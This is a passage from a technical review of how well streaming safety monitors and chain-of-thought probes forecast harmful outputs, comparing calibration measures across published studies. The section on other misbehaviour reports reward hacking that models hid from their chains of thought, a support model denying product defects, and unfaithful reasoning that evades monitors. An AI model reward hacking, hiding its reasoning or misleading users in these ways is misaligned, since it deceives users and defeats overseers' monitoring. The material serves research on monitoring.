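ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of model and prompts, and the lowest ECE in eight. The exception was Llama3-8B on S-Eval, where the activation classifier ShieldHead had a lower ECE, 0.0942. Averaged over all nine combinations, ProbGuard's Brier score was 79.6% lower and its ECE 71.9% lower than those of the best baseline, Qwen3Guard-Stream.

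### How fair was the comparison?

A monitor that always outputs 0.5 is never more than 0.5 from the target, so its Brier score here cannot exceed 0.25. Yet 60 of the 117 baseline scores are above 0.25. Every baseline exceeds it at least once, and three do so in all nine combinations. Scores this bad are mostly evidence that the baselines' outputs weren't forecasts of this event. Qwen3Guard-Stream judges whether the text is already harmful, and the guard models are designed for complete answers but were given ten tokens. Several baselines also use their own definitions of harm, while ProbGuard was trained with the same judge, sampling temperature and number of rollouts later used to score it.

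The paper mentions no recalibration of the baselines. Recalibrating them on some of the prompts and testing them on the rest would have removed most of the calibration error and left the more interesting differences in resolution.

The published numbers only loosely limit what a recalibrated monitor would score. For Qwen3Guard-Stream on Qwen3-8B's answers to PKU prompts, an evaluator could shift the forecasts in each of the ten ECE bins by the gap between the bin's average forecast and its observed rate of harm. The Brier score would then fall by the average squared gap. If every bin had the same gap of 0.0979, the score would fall by only 0.0096, to about 0.106. If the whole ECE came from a tenth of the prefixes, with forecasts that were wrong by almost 1, the score would fall to about 0.017. ProbGuard's Brier score could therefore be anywhere from an eighth to four-fifths of the recalibrated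 monitor's.

In a fairer comparison elsewhere in the paper, Huang and colleagues trained another version of their monitor on the same targets but gave it the tokens themselves instead of the probability-weighted averages.

| Model (PKU prompts) | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Tokens only, same targets | ProbGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1151 / 0.0979 | 0.0159 / 0.0179 | 0.0141 / 0.0249 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.1919 / 0.1802 | 0.0286 / 0.0409 | 0.0227 / 0.0275 |
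| Gemma2-9B | 0.0101 / 0.0088 | 0.0055 / 0.0058 | 0.0043 / 0.0070 |

The tokens-only version achieves 98% of ProbGuard's improvement over Qwen3Guard-Stream on Qwen3-8B and 97% on Llama3-8B. It also has a lower ECE than ProbGuard on two of the three models. So nearly all of the advantage on Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B seems to come from training on rollouts (with similar prompts and the same judge), and little from the next-token probabilities that the paper emphasizes. On Qwen3-8B, the typical error after subtracting the rollout noise estimated earlier is about 10 percentage points with tokens and 9 with probabilities. The monitor's size also matters little. A version with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.0218 on the same test, still far better than every baseline.

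### Did ProbGuard beat the base rate?

Huang and colleagues don't give the average risk for each model and prompt collection, so a reader can't calculate how well a constant forecast of that average would have scored. For Qwen3-8B on PKU, a third version of the monitor, which they trained on activations, allows a rough estimate. Its ECE was 0.0290, close to ProbGuard's, but its Brier score was 0.0886, six times ProbGuard's. A monitor with so little calibration error can hardly score much worse than the constant forecast, unless a few prefixes account for most of the error. The constant forecast should therefore score about 0.09 or more. It can't score above about 0.17, because the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.25, and about 0.08 of that is variation among the 16 rollouts of a single prefix.

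ProbGuard's 0.0141 is clearly better than that. Measured against single outcomes, ProbGuard scores the 0.097 calculated earlier and the base rate would score between 0.17 and 0.25, so ProbGuard's skill after ten tokens is roughly 40% to 60%. Qwen3Guard-Stream's 0.1151 could be better or worse than the constant forecast's score.

The same estimate implies that the judge rated at least a fifth of Qwen3-8B's answers in this test harmful. Ordinary traffic contains far less harm, and all of ProbGuard's training prompts were harmful. The average gap of 2.5 percentage points is also five times the 0.5% risk at which the operator in the earlier example starts sending answers to a second check. The test provides very little evidence about whether ProbGuard can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%.

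The base rate also explains why so many monitors look excellent on Gemma2-9B. If 1% of prefixes always led to harm and the rest never did, a monitor that always output 0 would score 0.01, about the same as Qwen3Guard-Stream did on PKU. Two other baselines, a guard model called PolyGuard and a set of activation classifiers called TPCs, scored worse on Gemma2-9B than on Qwen3-8B with all three prompt collections. If Gemma2-9B rarely writes anything harmful, we would expect monitors that usually output low values to look better on it and those that usually output high values to look worse, regardless of their skill.

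### From 5 tokens to 20

Huang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard at several prefix lengths. As the prefix grew from 5 to 20 tokens, ProbGuard's Brier score fell from 0.0174 to 0.0157 and its ECE from 0.0227 to 0.0140, with small fluctuations in between. They conclude that the monitor's forecasts improve as evidence accumulates.

The lower ECE is a real improvement, but the fall of 0.0017 in the Brier score is harder to interpret. As an answer gets longer, its risk usually moves towards 0 or 1, so the outcomes of its rollouts vary less. If the average of C(1 − C) dropped by 0.027 over those 15 tokens, lower rollout noise would explain the entire fall in the Brier score.

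Scoring forecasts against rollouts also hides the main benefit of waiting for more tokens. If the true risk moves from 20% to either 2% or 62%, a perfect forecaster has no error before or after, apart from noise, although its second forecast is far more informative. Scored against single outcomes, its expected Brier score would fall from 0.16 to about 0.08. Measuring how much 20 tokens reveal beyond 5 would therefore require single-outcome scores too.

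The test stops at 20 tokens, which is one sentence, perhaps two. ProbGuard was trained on prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens, so only the last few prefixes in the test are longer than those it was trained on. The results don't show whether it is calibrated at token 200, or whether it revises its forecasts coherently over the course of a single answer.

A further experiment used ProbGuard to stop Qwen3-8B's answers to jailbreak attempts after ten tokens. An average of 0.75% of attempts still succeeded, compared with 2.42% for Llama Guard 3 and 9.42% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Llama Guard 3 did best among the baselines even though its Brier score on PKU was 0.4007, while Qwen3Guard-Stream, which had the best average calibration of the baselines, let through almost four times as many attacks. Huang and colleagues had chosen a threshold for each method on held-out data, which can make up for poor calibration.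 However, the table of attack results gives no false alarm rates, and a monitor could score 0% by stopping every answer.

### StreamGuard's results

StreamGuard, the monitor of Kavumba and colleagues, might well be calibrated too. It is trained on rollout averages with the same kind of loss as ProbGuard and gives a score at every token, for answers of any length. But the paper and its appendices contain no Brier score, ECE or reliability diagram. The paper uses the phrase "benign calibration" to mean the false positive rate on harmless answers.

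The paper does measure classification and timing. StreamGuard raises an alarm after two consecutive scores above 0.5. Its largest version had an average F1 of 81.9 over six collections of responses, compared with 80.4 for the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream in its strict setting. On a test of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, StreamGuard had a false positive rate of 4.5%, and Qwen3Guard-Stream had 4.6%. StreamGuard took 9.5 milliseconds per decision, just under the 9.8 milliseconds that Llama3-8B needed to generate a token.

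The timing test used 813 unsafe responses in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. An alarm counts as on time if it comes before the end of that sentence.

| | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict) | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

These figures are weaker evidence of forecasting than they appear. In 91% of the responses, the marked sentence is the first one, so "on time" usually means within one sentence of the start. An alarm in the middle of the harmful sentence also counts, so a monitor that only detects existing harm can do well. And since every response is unsafe, a monitor that always raised an alarm would be on time in all 813 cases. The similar false positive rates suggest that StreamGuard's lead in on-time alarms doesn't come only from raising alarms more readily, but the lead is about 22 responses.

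StreamGuard's training targets are rollout averages, so checking its calibration would mostly mean computing the same averages for new prompts and comparing them with its scores. StreamGuard would also have been the most informative baseline for ProbGuard, which is trained on rollouts too but was compared with 13 baselines that are not.

### The Streaming Content Monitor and FineHarm

Li and colleagues built their data set, FineHarm, to train a monitor to identify the harmful words in a response. They started with about 43,000 responses, used a language model to label every sentence, and kept only the responses whose sentence labels agreed with the label of the whole response. They then labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful.

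During training, the monitor has one part that scores each token and another that scores the complete response from its last token. An extra term in the loss penalizes the monitor if it scores a response as harmful but gives no token a high score. In use, the monitor keeps only the token scorer and stops the response once enough tokens reach a threshold. For the largest version, Li and colleagues chose four tokens and a threshold of 0.7, which gave the best F1.

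With those settings, the monitor's average F1 for harmful and harmless responses was 97.5. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their text, and had seen 18% of the text on average when it stopped. A model of the same size trained on complete responses scored 92.8 when it read the whole text. On unfinished text, its F1 fell to 78.6, and it wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless responses. The guard models in ProbGuard's test may also perform worse on unfinished text, since they too learned from complete text.

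The paper and its appendices give no calibration results for the Streaming Content Monitor, and its labels make good calibration unlikely. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, only 32.8% of the words are labeled "harmful". A scorer that matched these labels perfectly would average 0.33 over an answer that was certain to be harmful, and would drop to 0 at every "of" and "the". Because these drops are predictable, the scores couldn't be coherent forecasts either. An operator could sensibly count high scores, but couldn't treat any single score as an estimate of risk. Huang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.16 on Qwen3-8B's answers to PKU prompts, as these labels would lead one to expect.

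### What other developers measure

Two more streaming monitors show the same preference for alarm statistics.

| Monitor | Main results | Calibration on unfinished answers |
|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard (Huang and colleagues) | Brier score, ECE, successful attacks | Yes, at 5 to 20 tokens |
| StreamGuard (Kavumba and colleagues) | F1, on-time and missed alarms, false positives, speed | None |
| Streaming Content Monitor (Li and colleagues) | Precision, recall, F1, share of text read | None |
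| *Kelp* | F1 for final and for any-token decisions, harmful outputs remaining, speed | None among the main results |
| SentGuard (Yu and colleagues) | Detection by sentence, false positives at any point, F1 | None among the main results |

SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, on average over five test sets, and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. On one of the test sets, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of safe responses at least once. Each of these results describes a monitor at a single threshold and doesn't show how it would perform at another.

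*Kelp* shows how a training goal that helps with alarms can rule out calibration. Its monitor reduced the share of harmful outputs from 16.5% to 2.0% in one test, and added about 0.4 milliseconds per token. Its loss pushes the first ten tokens towards "benign" and penalizes any fall in the harm score. The penalty makes the alarms more stable, but a calibrated forecast has to be able to fall. Its revisions average zero, so if it never fell, it could never rise either.

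### Guard models on finished text and partial prompts

Calibration results are easier to find for guard models that read complete text. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 of these models, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven collections of prompts and responses. The table shows averages for six of the models. The outcomes here are yes-or-no labels, so the Brier scores aren't comparable with ProbGuard's.

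| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.63 |

Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 9B look similar on the first two measures, but Llama Guard 4's log score is four times as high, so it must have given some wrong answers a probability close to 1. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Qwen3Guard 8B had an ECE of 0.032 on one set of responses and 0.269 on a set of prompts from OpenAI, so its ECE doesn't mean much unless the dataset is named.

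The ECE in this study compares a model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right, so overconfidence in one verdict can cancel underconfidence in the other. Suppose a guard gives half the texts a 90% risk, and 80% of those are harmful, while it gives the other half a 10% risk, and none of those are. Its confidence in every verdict is 90%, and 90% of its verdicts are right, so this ECE is zero. An ECE that compared the forecast risk with the frequency of harm would be 0.10.

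Unusually, LLaDA-Guard estimates how likely the text would be if its label were "unsafe" and how likely it would be if the label were "safe", then converts the ratio into a probability that the text is unsafe, assuming both labels are equally common. An operator who knows the actual base rate can use that instead. For example, a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes a risk of about 0.9% if one text in a thousand is unsafe. This correction works only if the safe and unsafe texts each resemble those the model learned from.

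Lek and colleagues also ran a test closer to streaming, plotting how guard models' scores change as the models receive more of a prompt. They revealed prompts in steps of 10%, taking them from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Most models' scores jumped from low to near certainty when a suspicious phrase appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's rose more smoothly. Lek and colleagues interpret the jumps as a sign that the other models react to superficial cues.

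That may be right, but calibrated forecasts can jump too. After "How do I kill a", for example, the next word may show whether the request is harmful. A better test would be whether the jumps tend to reverse. The curves also cover prompts people had already written, not answers a model was still generating, so they can't show how well any of these guards would forecast harm in an unfinished answer.

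In another experiment in the study, Lek and colleagues attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, for 250 pairs, and asked each guard model to judge the response. The unsafe prompt raised the average probability of harm by 39 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 29 for WildGuard, 10 for LLaDA-Guard, and 2 or less for two models that use separate instructions for judging responses. A forecast should depend heavily on the prompt at the first token of an answer, when there is little other evidence, but hardly at all by the last token of a refusal. If an unsafe prompt still raises a guard model's estimate by then, a monitor built on that model would overstate the risk of refusals most when they are nearly finished.

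## How early does a chain of thought reveal its outcome?

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it begins its answer. If a monitor can forecast harm from that reasoning, the operator can act before the user sees anything. Several groups have measured how soon refusals, tool calls and answers become predictable. Often a classifier can predict them before the model has written any reasoning.

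### Forecasting refusals from part of the reasoning

Chan and colleagues tested five open reasoning models: three sizes of s1.1 and two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Training on mathematics and science had made such models more willing to answer harmful requests. The prompts came from StrongReject (313 prompts), SORRY-Bench (450) and HarmBench (200), which are benchmarks of harmful requests. Wherever the researchers cut a chain of thought short, the model answered immediately, and the benchmark's own judge labeled that answer.

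One of their monitors was a *linear probe*, here a logistic regression on the model's activations at the last token of the prefix. The others read the text, and included GPT-4.1-nano, the benchmarks' harmfulness classifiers, and ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned for the task. The table gives F1 scores for s1.1-7B with 500 tokens of reasoning. F1 here combines precision (the share of "safe" predictions that are right) with recall (the share of safe answers that the monitor identifies).

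| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| Harmfulness classifier, whole chain | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| ModernBERT | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Always "safe" | 43 | 39 | 50 |

The last row is derived from the share of safe answers (27%, 24% and 33% on the three benchmarks) and is not a result from the paper. GPT-4.1-nano beat the constant prediction in that row by only 5 to 12 points.

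The probe was clearly better on s1.1-7B, but F1 depends on the cutoff that turns a score into a yes-or-no prediction. The area under the precision-recall curve covers every cutoff, and by that measure the probe has no lead on StrongReject for the two distilled models. A harmfulness classifier that scored each paragraph and kept the highest score reached 53.2 and 61.1, while the probe reached 52.7 and 54.2. In F1, the probe had led the same classifier by 13.5 and 5.6 points. Some of the text monitors' apparent weakness therefore comes from poorly chosen cutoffs, which refitting could correct.

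Seven computer science graduate students also tried the task on 60 chains. Their average F1 was 0.57, or 0.52 for those who had access to 100 labeled examples. A probe trained on 100 examples did better than either group. The students were right 76% to 78% of the time, but up to 75% of the answers in these datasets were unsafe, so someone who always predicted "unsafe" might have been right about as often. The F1 figures are also very uncertain because perhaps 15 of the 60 answers were safe.

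To test earlier forecasts, Chan and colleagues let s1.1-7B reason for up to 4,000 tokens, or about 240 sentences, and used the start of each chain to predict the answer the model would give after more reasoning. With 30 to 40 sentences, the probe predicted answers 50 sentences later with an F1 of 50 to 60. With five sentences or fewer, F1 fell to between 35 and 40, which is no better than always predicting "safe" if the share of safe answers was similar to before.

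Probes trained on the answer that immediately follows the prefix predicted these later answers better than probes trained on the later answers themselves. Chan and colleagues take this to mean that the model settles its stance early, but sample size might also explain it. Each prompt supplies only one training example for a given prefix length and distance ahead, but about 240 if every cut counts. In another test, F1 for the final answer rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, so the reasoning added information throughout.

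### What the prompt already reveals

Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the chain of thought to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. They used 2,500 harmful and 6,750 benign prompts and four models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B). The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. This rose to 0.90 to 0.97 when they merged the harmful and benign prompts, presumably because telling the two kinds of prompt apart already helps predict refusal.

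Other decisions are predictable just as early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted before any reasoning whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search engine. The AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, predicted answers to yes-or-no questions, with AUROCs above 0.9 in most cases. The exception was logical deduction, where the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also helped most on that task, raising the accuracy of the model Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%.

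Probes that read activations at the start of a rollout mostly measure the prompt, because every rollout of a prompt starts from the same activations. Such a probe cannot distinguish the rollouts that will end in harm from the others, so at best it outputs the prompt's average risk. Ri and colleagues compared their probe with a text classifier that performed close to chance, but the classifier received only the first generated token, which carries almost no information about the request. A classifier that reads the whole prompt would have been a more useful baseline.

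*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) used a probe to predict, after four tokens of reasoning, whether Qwen3-8B would solve a mathematics problem, with an AUROC of 0.84. Half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. A baseline that used only the easy or hard label would have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe detected more than this label, since its AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half. It may have done so partly by predicting which chains would run out of space, because 566 of the 1,500 chains were unfinished at the 512-token limit.

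### How much is undecided after a fifth of the reasoning?

Ri and colleagues used their truncated chains, described earlier, to measure how much the outcome still varies once part of the reasoning is fixed. If q is the share of the eight responses from a cut that refuse, their *continuation variance* is

E[4q(1 − q)].

The measure of disagreement is 0 if the eight responses always agree. It was below 0.2 for all four models after 20% of the reasoning and fell further after that.

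This number limits how sharp a calibrated monitor can be, because it determines the noise floor. If R is the true probability of refusal from a given prefix, the floor against single outcomes is E[R(1 − R)]. Eight samples understate the spread slightly. On average,

E[4q(1 − q)] = 4 × (1 − 1/8) × E[R(1 − R)] = 3.5 × E[R(1 − R)].

A continuation variance of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a Brier score of 0.2/3.5 = 0.057. The measured variances were below 0.2, so the best possible score at this stage is below 0.057.

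Ri and colleagues compare their results with 0.875, the value for a fair coin, which is a generous comparison for a model that rarely refuses. The table shows what the continuation variance would be if the prefix revealed nothing, calculated from each model's refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts. This assumes the experiment used the two kinds of prompt in the same proportions as their main test. The last column shows the skill of a perfect monitor, relative to always forecasting the average refusal rate, if the continuation variance were exactly 0.2.

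| Model | Average refusal rate | Variance if the prefix reveals nothing | Skill of a perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 0.30 | 32% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 25% | 0.66 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 45% | 0.87 | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% | 0.85 | 77% |

For three of the models, a perfect monitor could have a skill of at least 70% after a fifth of the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the published limit of 0.2 guarantees much less skill, because it is two-thirds of the value for an uninformative prefix. The table doesn't show how much of this skill comes from the reasoning. If the prompt alone determines most outcomes, continuation variance would be low even before any reasoning. To measure what the first fifth adds, an evaluator would compare the continuation variance after it with the variation between complete chains sampled from the same prompt.

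Ri and colleagues may also have forced an immediate answer at each cut. If so, the limit of 0.057 applies only to forecasts of that answer. The limit for forecasts of the eventual answer could be higher, because more reasoning might change the outcome.

In another experiment, they sampled 32 responses per prompt with thinking turned off and 32 with it turned on. The majority decision was the same in both settings for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. In the worst case, an immediate answer would poorly predict the eventual one for about 30% of prompts. The first-token AUROC doesn't have this problem, because its labels come from responses that followed a complete chain of thought.

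### Commitment points and dips in the middle

How early an answer becomes predictable depends on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. Their probe predicted the model's final answer from the activations of all tokens so far. On MMLU-Redux, it was usually right near the start of the reasoning, and in 215 of 522 chains from DeepSeek-R1, its confidence was at least 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, its accuracy started near chance and improved gradually.

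A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the same reasoning as text and lagged far behind the probe on MMLU-Redux. The researchers had told it to name an answer only if the text so far was sufficient to predict one, to discourage it from solving the question itself. This suited their goal of finding reasoning that conceals a decision the model that wrote it has already made. But it isn't a fair test of forecasting, because a forecaster can use its own knowledge of the question.

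Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to locate the point where the answer is settled. They made the model answer after every sentence and found the sentence that increased its confidence the most. In GPT-OSS-20B's chains, this increase was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The increase came after 43% to 68% of the tokens for GPT-OSS-20B and after only 13% to 23% for a Gemma 4 model.

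The sharp jump is partly a result of how the chains were selected. The analysis included only chains in which reasoning had raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5, so every chain had to contain a large rise somewhere. It also located the largest jump by looking back over the finished chain. A probe that had to detect the jump during generation did well on GPT-OSS-20B, firing within two sentences after the jump in 92% of chains and too early in 6%. On the Gemma model, the probe missed the jump in 25% of chains from the kind of mathematics problems used for training.

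In some studies, the outcome becomes harder to predict partway through the chain. Ri and colleagues found that the activations of refusing and complying chains were far apart at the first token, close together in the middle and far apart again at the end. The accuracy of Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes similarly dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly perfect.

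This doesn't mean the outcome becomes less predictable, since more text can't make an ideal forecaster worse on average for a fixed set of chains. The probes in these two studies read one position at a time, like the monitor in the earlier example that reads only the latest chunk. In the middle of a chain, a token's activations may mostly reflect the current step of the argument. Boppana and colleagues found that single-token linear probes performed near chance on their task, while the probe that combined all earlier tokens worked. David's probe also did worse at later positions because the easy problems had finished and only the hard ones remained.

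### Misbehavior other than answering harmful requests

Monitors that read chains of thought also look for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in training or testing without doing what its developers intended. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had learned to write code that passed the visible tests but often failed hidden ones, without revealing this in its chain of thought. It reward hacked on 86.3% of attempts. A text monitor flagged 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of the other attempts, so a flagged attempt was less likely to be a hack (about 75%) than an attempt chosen at random (86%).

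The researchers then trained the model to write reasoning that made its output easier to predict, without using any labels of misbehavior. Hacking fell to 26.6% of attempts, and the same monitor flagged 37.4% of the hacks and 3.9% of the other attempts. The chance of a hack was therefore 78% when the monitor raised an alarm and 19% when it did not. A calibrated forecast based on the alarm would have a skill of about 20%, compared with almost zero before the training. In a second experiment, on a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects, the same kind of training reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases with a defect and raised the share of denials that the monitor caught from 39.5% to 93.1%.

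Anwar and colleagues also repeated the prefix test of Chan and colleagues. On HarmBench, a text monitor's F1 for safe answers rose from 63.0 to 82.0 after training, and an activation probe's rose from 80.3 to 87.4. These scores are higher than those in the earlier study, but about three-quarters of this model's answers were safe before training. If the prefixes had a similar mix, always predicting "safe" would have an F1 of 85 before training and 90 afterward, higher than either monitor. Both monitors also improved on *balanced accuracy*, the average of accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases, which doesn't depend on the mix. It rose from 63.8% to 74.6% for the text monitor and from 71.4% to 80.2% for the probe.

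Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, scored every token of the reasoning for signs of reward hacking. They trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of a model fine-tuned on examples of hacking from those of a control model. The average score started high and then fell for a Llama model, but rose late in the reasoning for a Qwen model. The researchers call the score a probability, but the average of a calibrated forecast would stay the same throughout the reasoning, as long as each position covers the same outputs. The scores may still show where in the reasoning the signs of hacking are strongest, which is closer to boundary detection than to forecasting.

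### When the text leaves the outcome open

In an example from Chan and colleagues, a model writes in its reasoning that a request is illegal and that it shouldn't answer, then gives harmful instructions. Researchers call reasoning *unfaithful* if it doesn't reflect how the model reaches its answer. A text monitor can still be calibrated when reasoning is unfaithful, but the unfaithfulness can keep its forecasts from being sharp.

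Suppose 30% of the chains of thought in which a model calls a request illegal still end in a harmful answer. A text monitor that can't tell these chains apart should output 30% for all of them, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. If a probe on the activations can separate the two-thirds with a 10% risk from the third with a 70% risk, its Brier score is 0.13. Both monitors are calibrated. A text monitor that output 5% because the model called the request illegal would underestimate the risk, but recalibration would only raise its forecast to 30%.

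The stance of a chain's text can also change when the risk does not. Ri and colleagues had three language models label each sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance or neutral. The stance switched at least once in 15% to 34% of chains. The researchers then cut the chains before and after each switch and sampled 100 responses from each cut. Between 71% and 92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the final response. A monitor whose forecasts followed the stance of the text would therefore move up and down too much and fail the movement test described earlier.

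Gao briefly proves the earlier point that activations add no information in principle to the inputs that produced them. In practice, a text monitor can fail because the text omits relevant information or because the monitor misreads it. Chan and colleagues' results don't clearly distinguish between these explanations. Their GPT monitors received instructions and sometimes examples, but OpenAI's moderation policy prevented the researchers from fine-tuning GPT-4.1 for the task.

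*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) provides some evidence that missing information is a larger problem than weak monitors, at least for reward hacking. Most of the monitor's errors were missed hacks, often because the reasoning had shrunk to a few uninformative phrases. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised the paper's two detection scores, which had a maximum of 0.34, by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average.

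### Turning a probe's score into a probability

Very few of these studies check calibration. Chan and colleagues report F1 and precision-recall areas, Ri and colleagues report AUROC and balanced accuracy, and Wilhelm and colleagues report F1. Ri and colleagues chose their cutoff from the data instead of using 0.5 because a probe may rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Boppana and colleagues did publish calibration curves for DeepSeek-R1, and the probe's confidence closely matched its accuracy on both sets of questions, so they could end the reasoning once confidence reached 95%. On MMLU-Redux, this used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of the original performance.

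Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration, so calibration needs a separate check. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of models' sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems, the monitor with the highest AUROC also had the highest ECE, 0.171. Conversely, in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026), a method improved the Brier score on a set of competition mathematics problems, although simpler methods ranked the chains better.

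Developers often use *class weighting* when one outcome is rare, and it makes miscalibration almost certain. It makes each rare case count for more in the loss, so that the two classes have equal influence. David used it, as did Chan and colleagues. If a share b of the training examples is harmful, balanced weights multiply the odds of harm in the best forecast by (1 − b)/b. With 75% of examples harmful, the odds fall to a third of their true value, so a true risk of 90% becomes a score of 75%. With 10% harmful, the odds are nine times too high.

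In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the calibrated monitor output 40% for answers with the warning sign and 2.5% for those without it. If it were trained with balanced weights, it would output 86% and 19%. Its AUROC would still be 0.83, but its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.22 and its Brier score from 0.0675 to 0.13, which is worse than the 0.09 of a constant forecast. The classifiers in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) were trained with balanced weights or extra copies of the rarer class, so the paper leaves out the ECE and the Brier score. It describes the classifiers' outputs as scores, not probabilities.

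If the weights are known, the simplest correction is to divide the odds by the same factor. In the example, dividing by nine turns 86% back into 40%. But a real probe may also be overconfident because it has fitted noise in a small training set, so it is safer to refit the scores on new data:

1. Set aside prompts that played no part in training, and keep all the prefixes of a prompt together.
2. Fit a logistic regression, without class weights, that predicts the outcome from the log-odds of the probe's score. This is called *Platt scaling*. The intercept corrects for the weighting, and a slope below 1 corrects for overconfidence.
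3. Check the result on a third set of prompts, separately at several positions in the chain. If the errors differ by position, add the number of sentences so far to the regression.

Isotonic regression can replace Platt scaling's logistic curve if there is enough data. *NEXUS* (2026), which describes a safety monitor for agents that use tools, compared the two methods on 128 test cases. Both greatly reduced the ECE. Isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score, but the developers chose Platt scaling because it had the lower ECE and was less likely to overfit their small calibration set.

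Refitting gives probabilities that apply to the population and event in the refitting data. Benchmarks of harmful requests contain far more harm than ordinary traffic, so the base rate needs the same kind of correction as before. Refitting Chan and colleagues' probe to their standard labels would give the risk of a harmful answer if the model answers where its chain is cut off. An operator who intends to let the model finish thinking should instead refit the probe to the answers that follow complete chains.

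## How can calibration be checked after the monitor starts stopping outputs?

During testing, an evaluator can let every output finish and compare the monitor's forecasts with the judge's labels. Once the monitor starts stopping outputs, nobody sees how the stopped ones would have ended. Social scientists call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail decisions. If a court detains a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have failed to appear, which is what bail risk scores forecast.

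### Why completed outputs mislead

Suppose the earlier example has 10,000 answers instead of 1,000, and 1,000 of them would end in harm if allowed to finish. At token 50, the calibrated monitor forecasts a 40% chance of harm for 2,000 answers and 2.5% for the other 8,000. By token 200, it forecasts 75% for 1,200 answers. The operator stops those and lets the rest finish.

| Forecast at token 50 | Answers | Would end in harm | Stopped at token 200 | Completed | Harmful among completed |
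|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| 2.5% | 8,000 | 200 (2.5%) | 200 | 7,800 | 50 (0.6%) |

The forecasts at token 50 were perfectly calibrated, but an evaluator who scored only the completed answers would find the monitor overconfident, because it had stopped harmful answers before they finished. Its high forecasts of 40% would be eight times the observed 5% rate of harm. Its AUROC would appear to be 0.70 instead of 0.83, and its skill −1.25 instead of 0.25. A developer who recalibrated the monitor on these outcomes would replace the correct 40% forecasts with 5%.

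Counting every stopped answer as harmful doesn't work either. It would put the rate of harm in the first row at 52.5%, and a monitor that stopped answers at random would seem to be right every time it stopped one. Without more information, the true rate in that row could be anything from 2.5%, if no stopped answer was harmful, to 52.5%, if all were. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives similar ranges for the average loss in the worst cases and calculates which additional outcomes would narrow them most for a given cost.

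Medical forecasters have studied the same problem, because doctors tend to treat the patients most at risk. In *Prediction under interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven (2023) simulated a correct model of patients' risk without treatment. When they scored it only on patients who stayed untreated, it looked miscalibrated and worse than a constant forecast.

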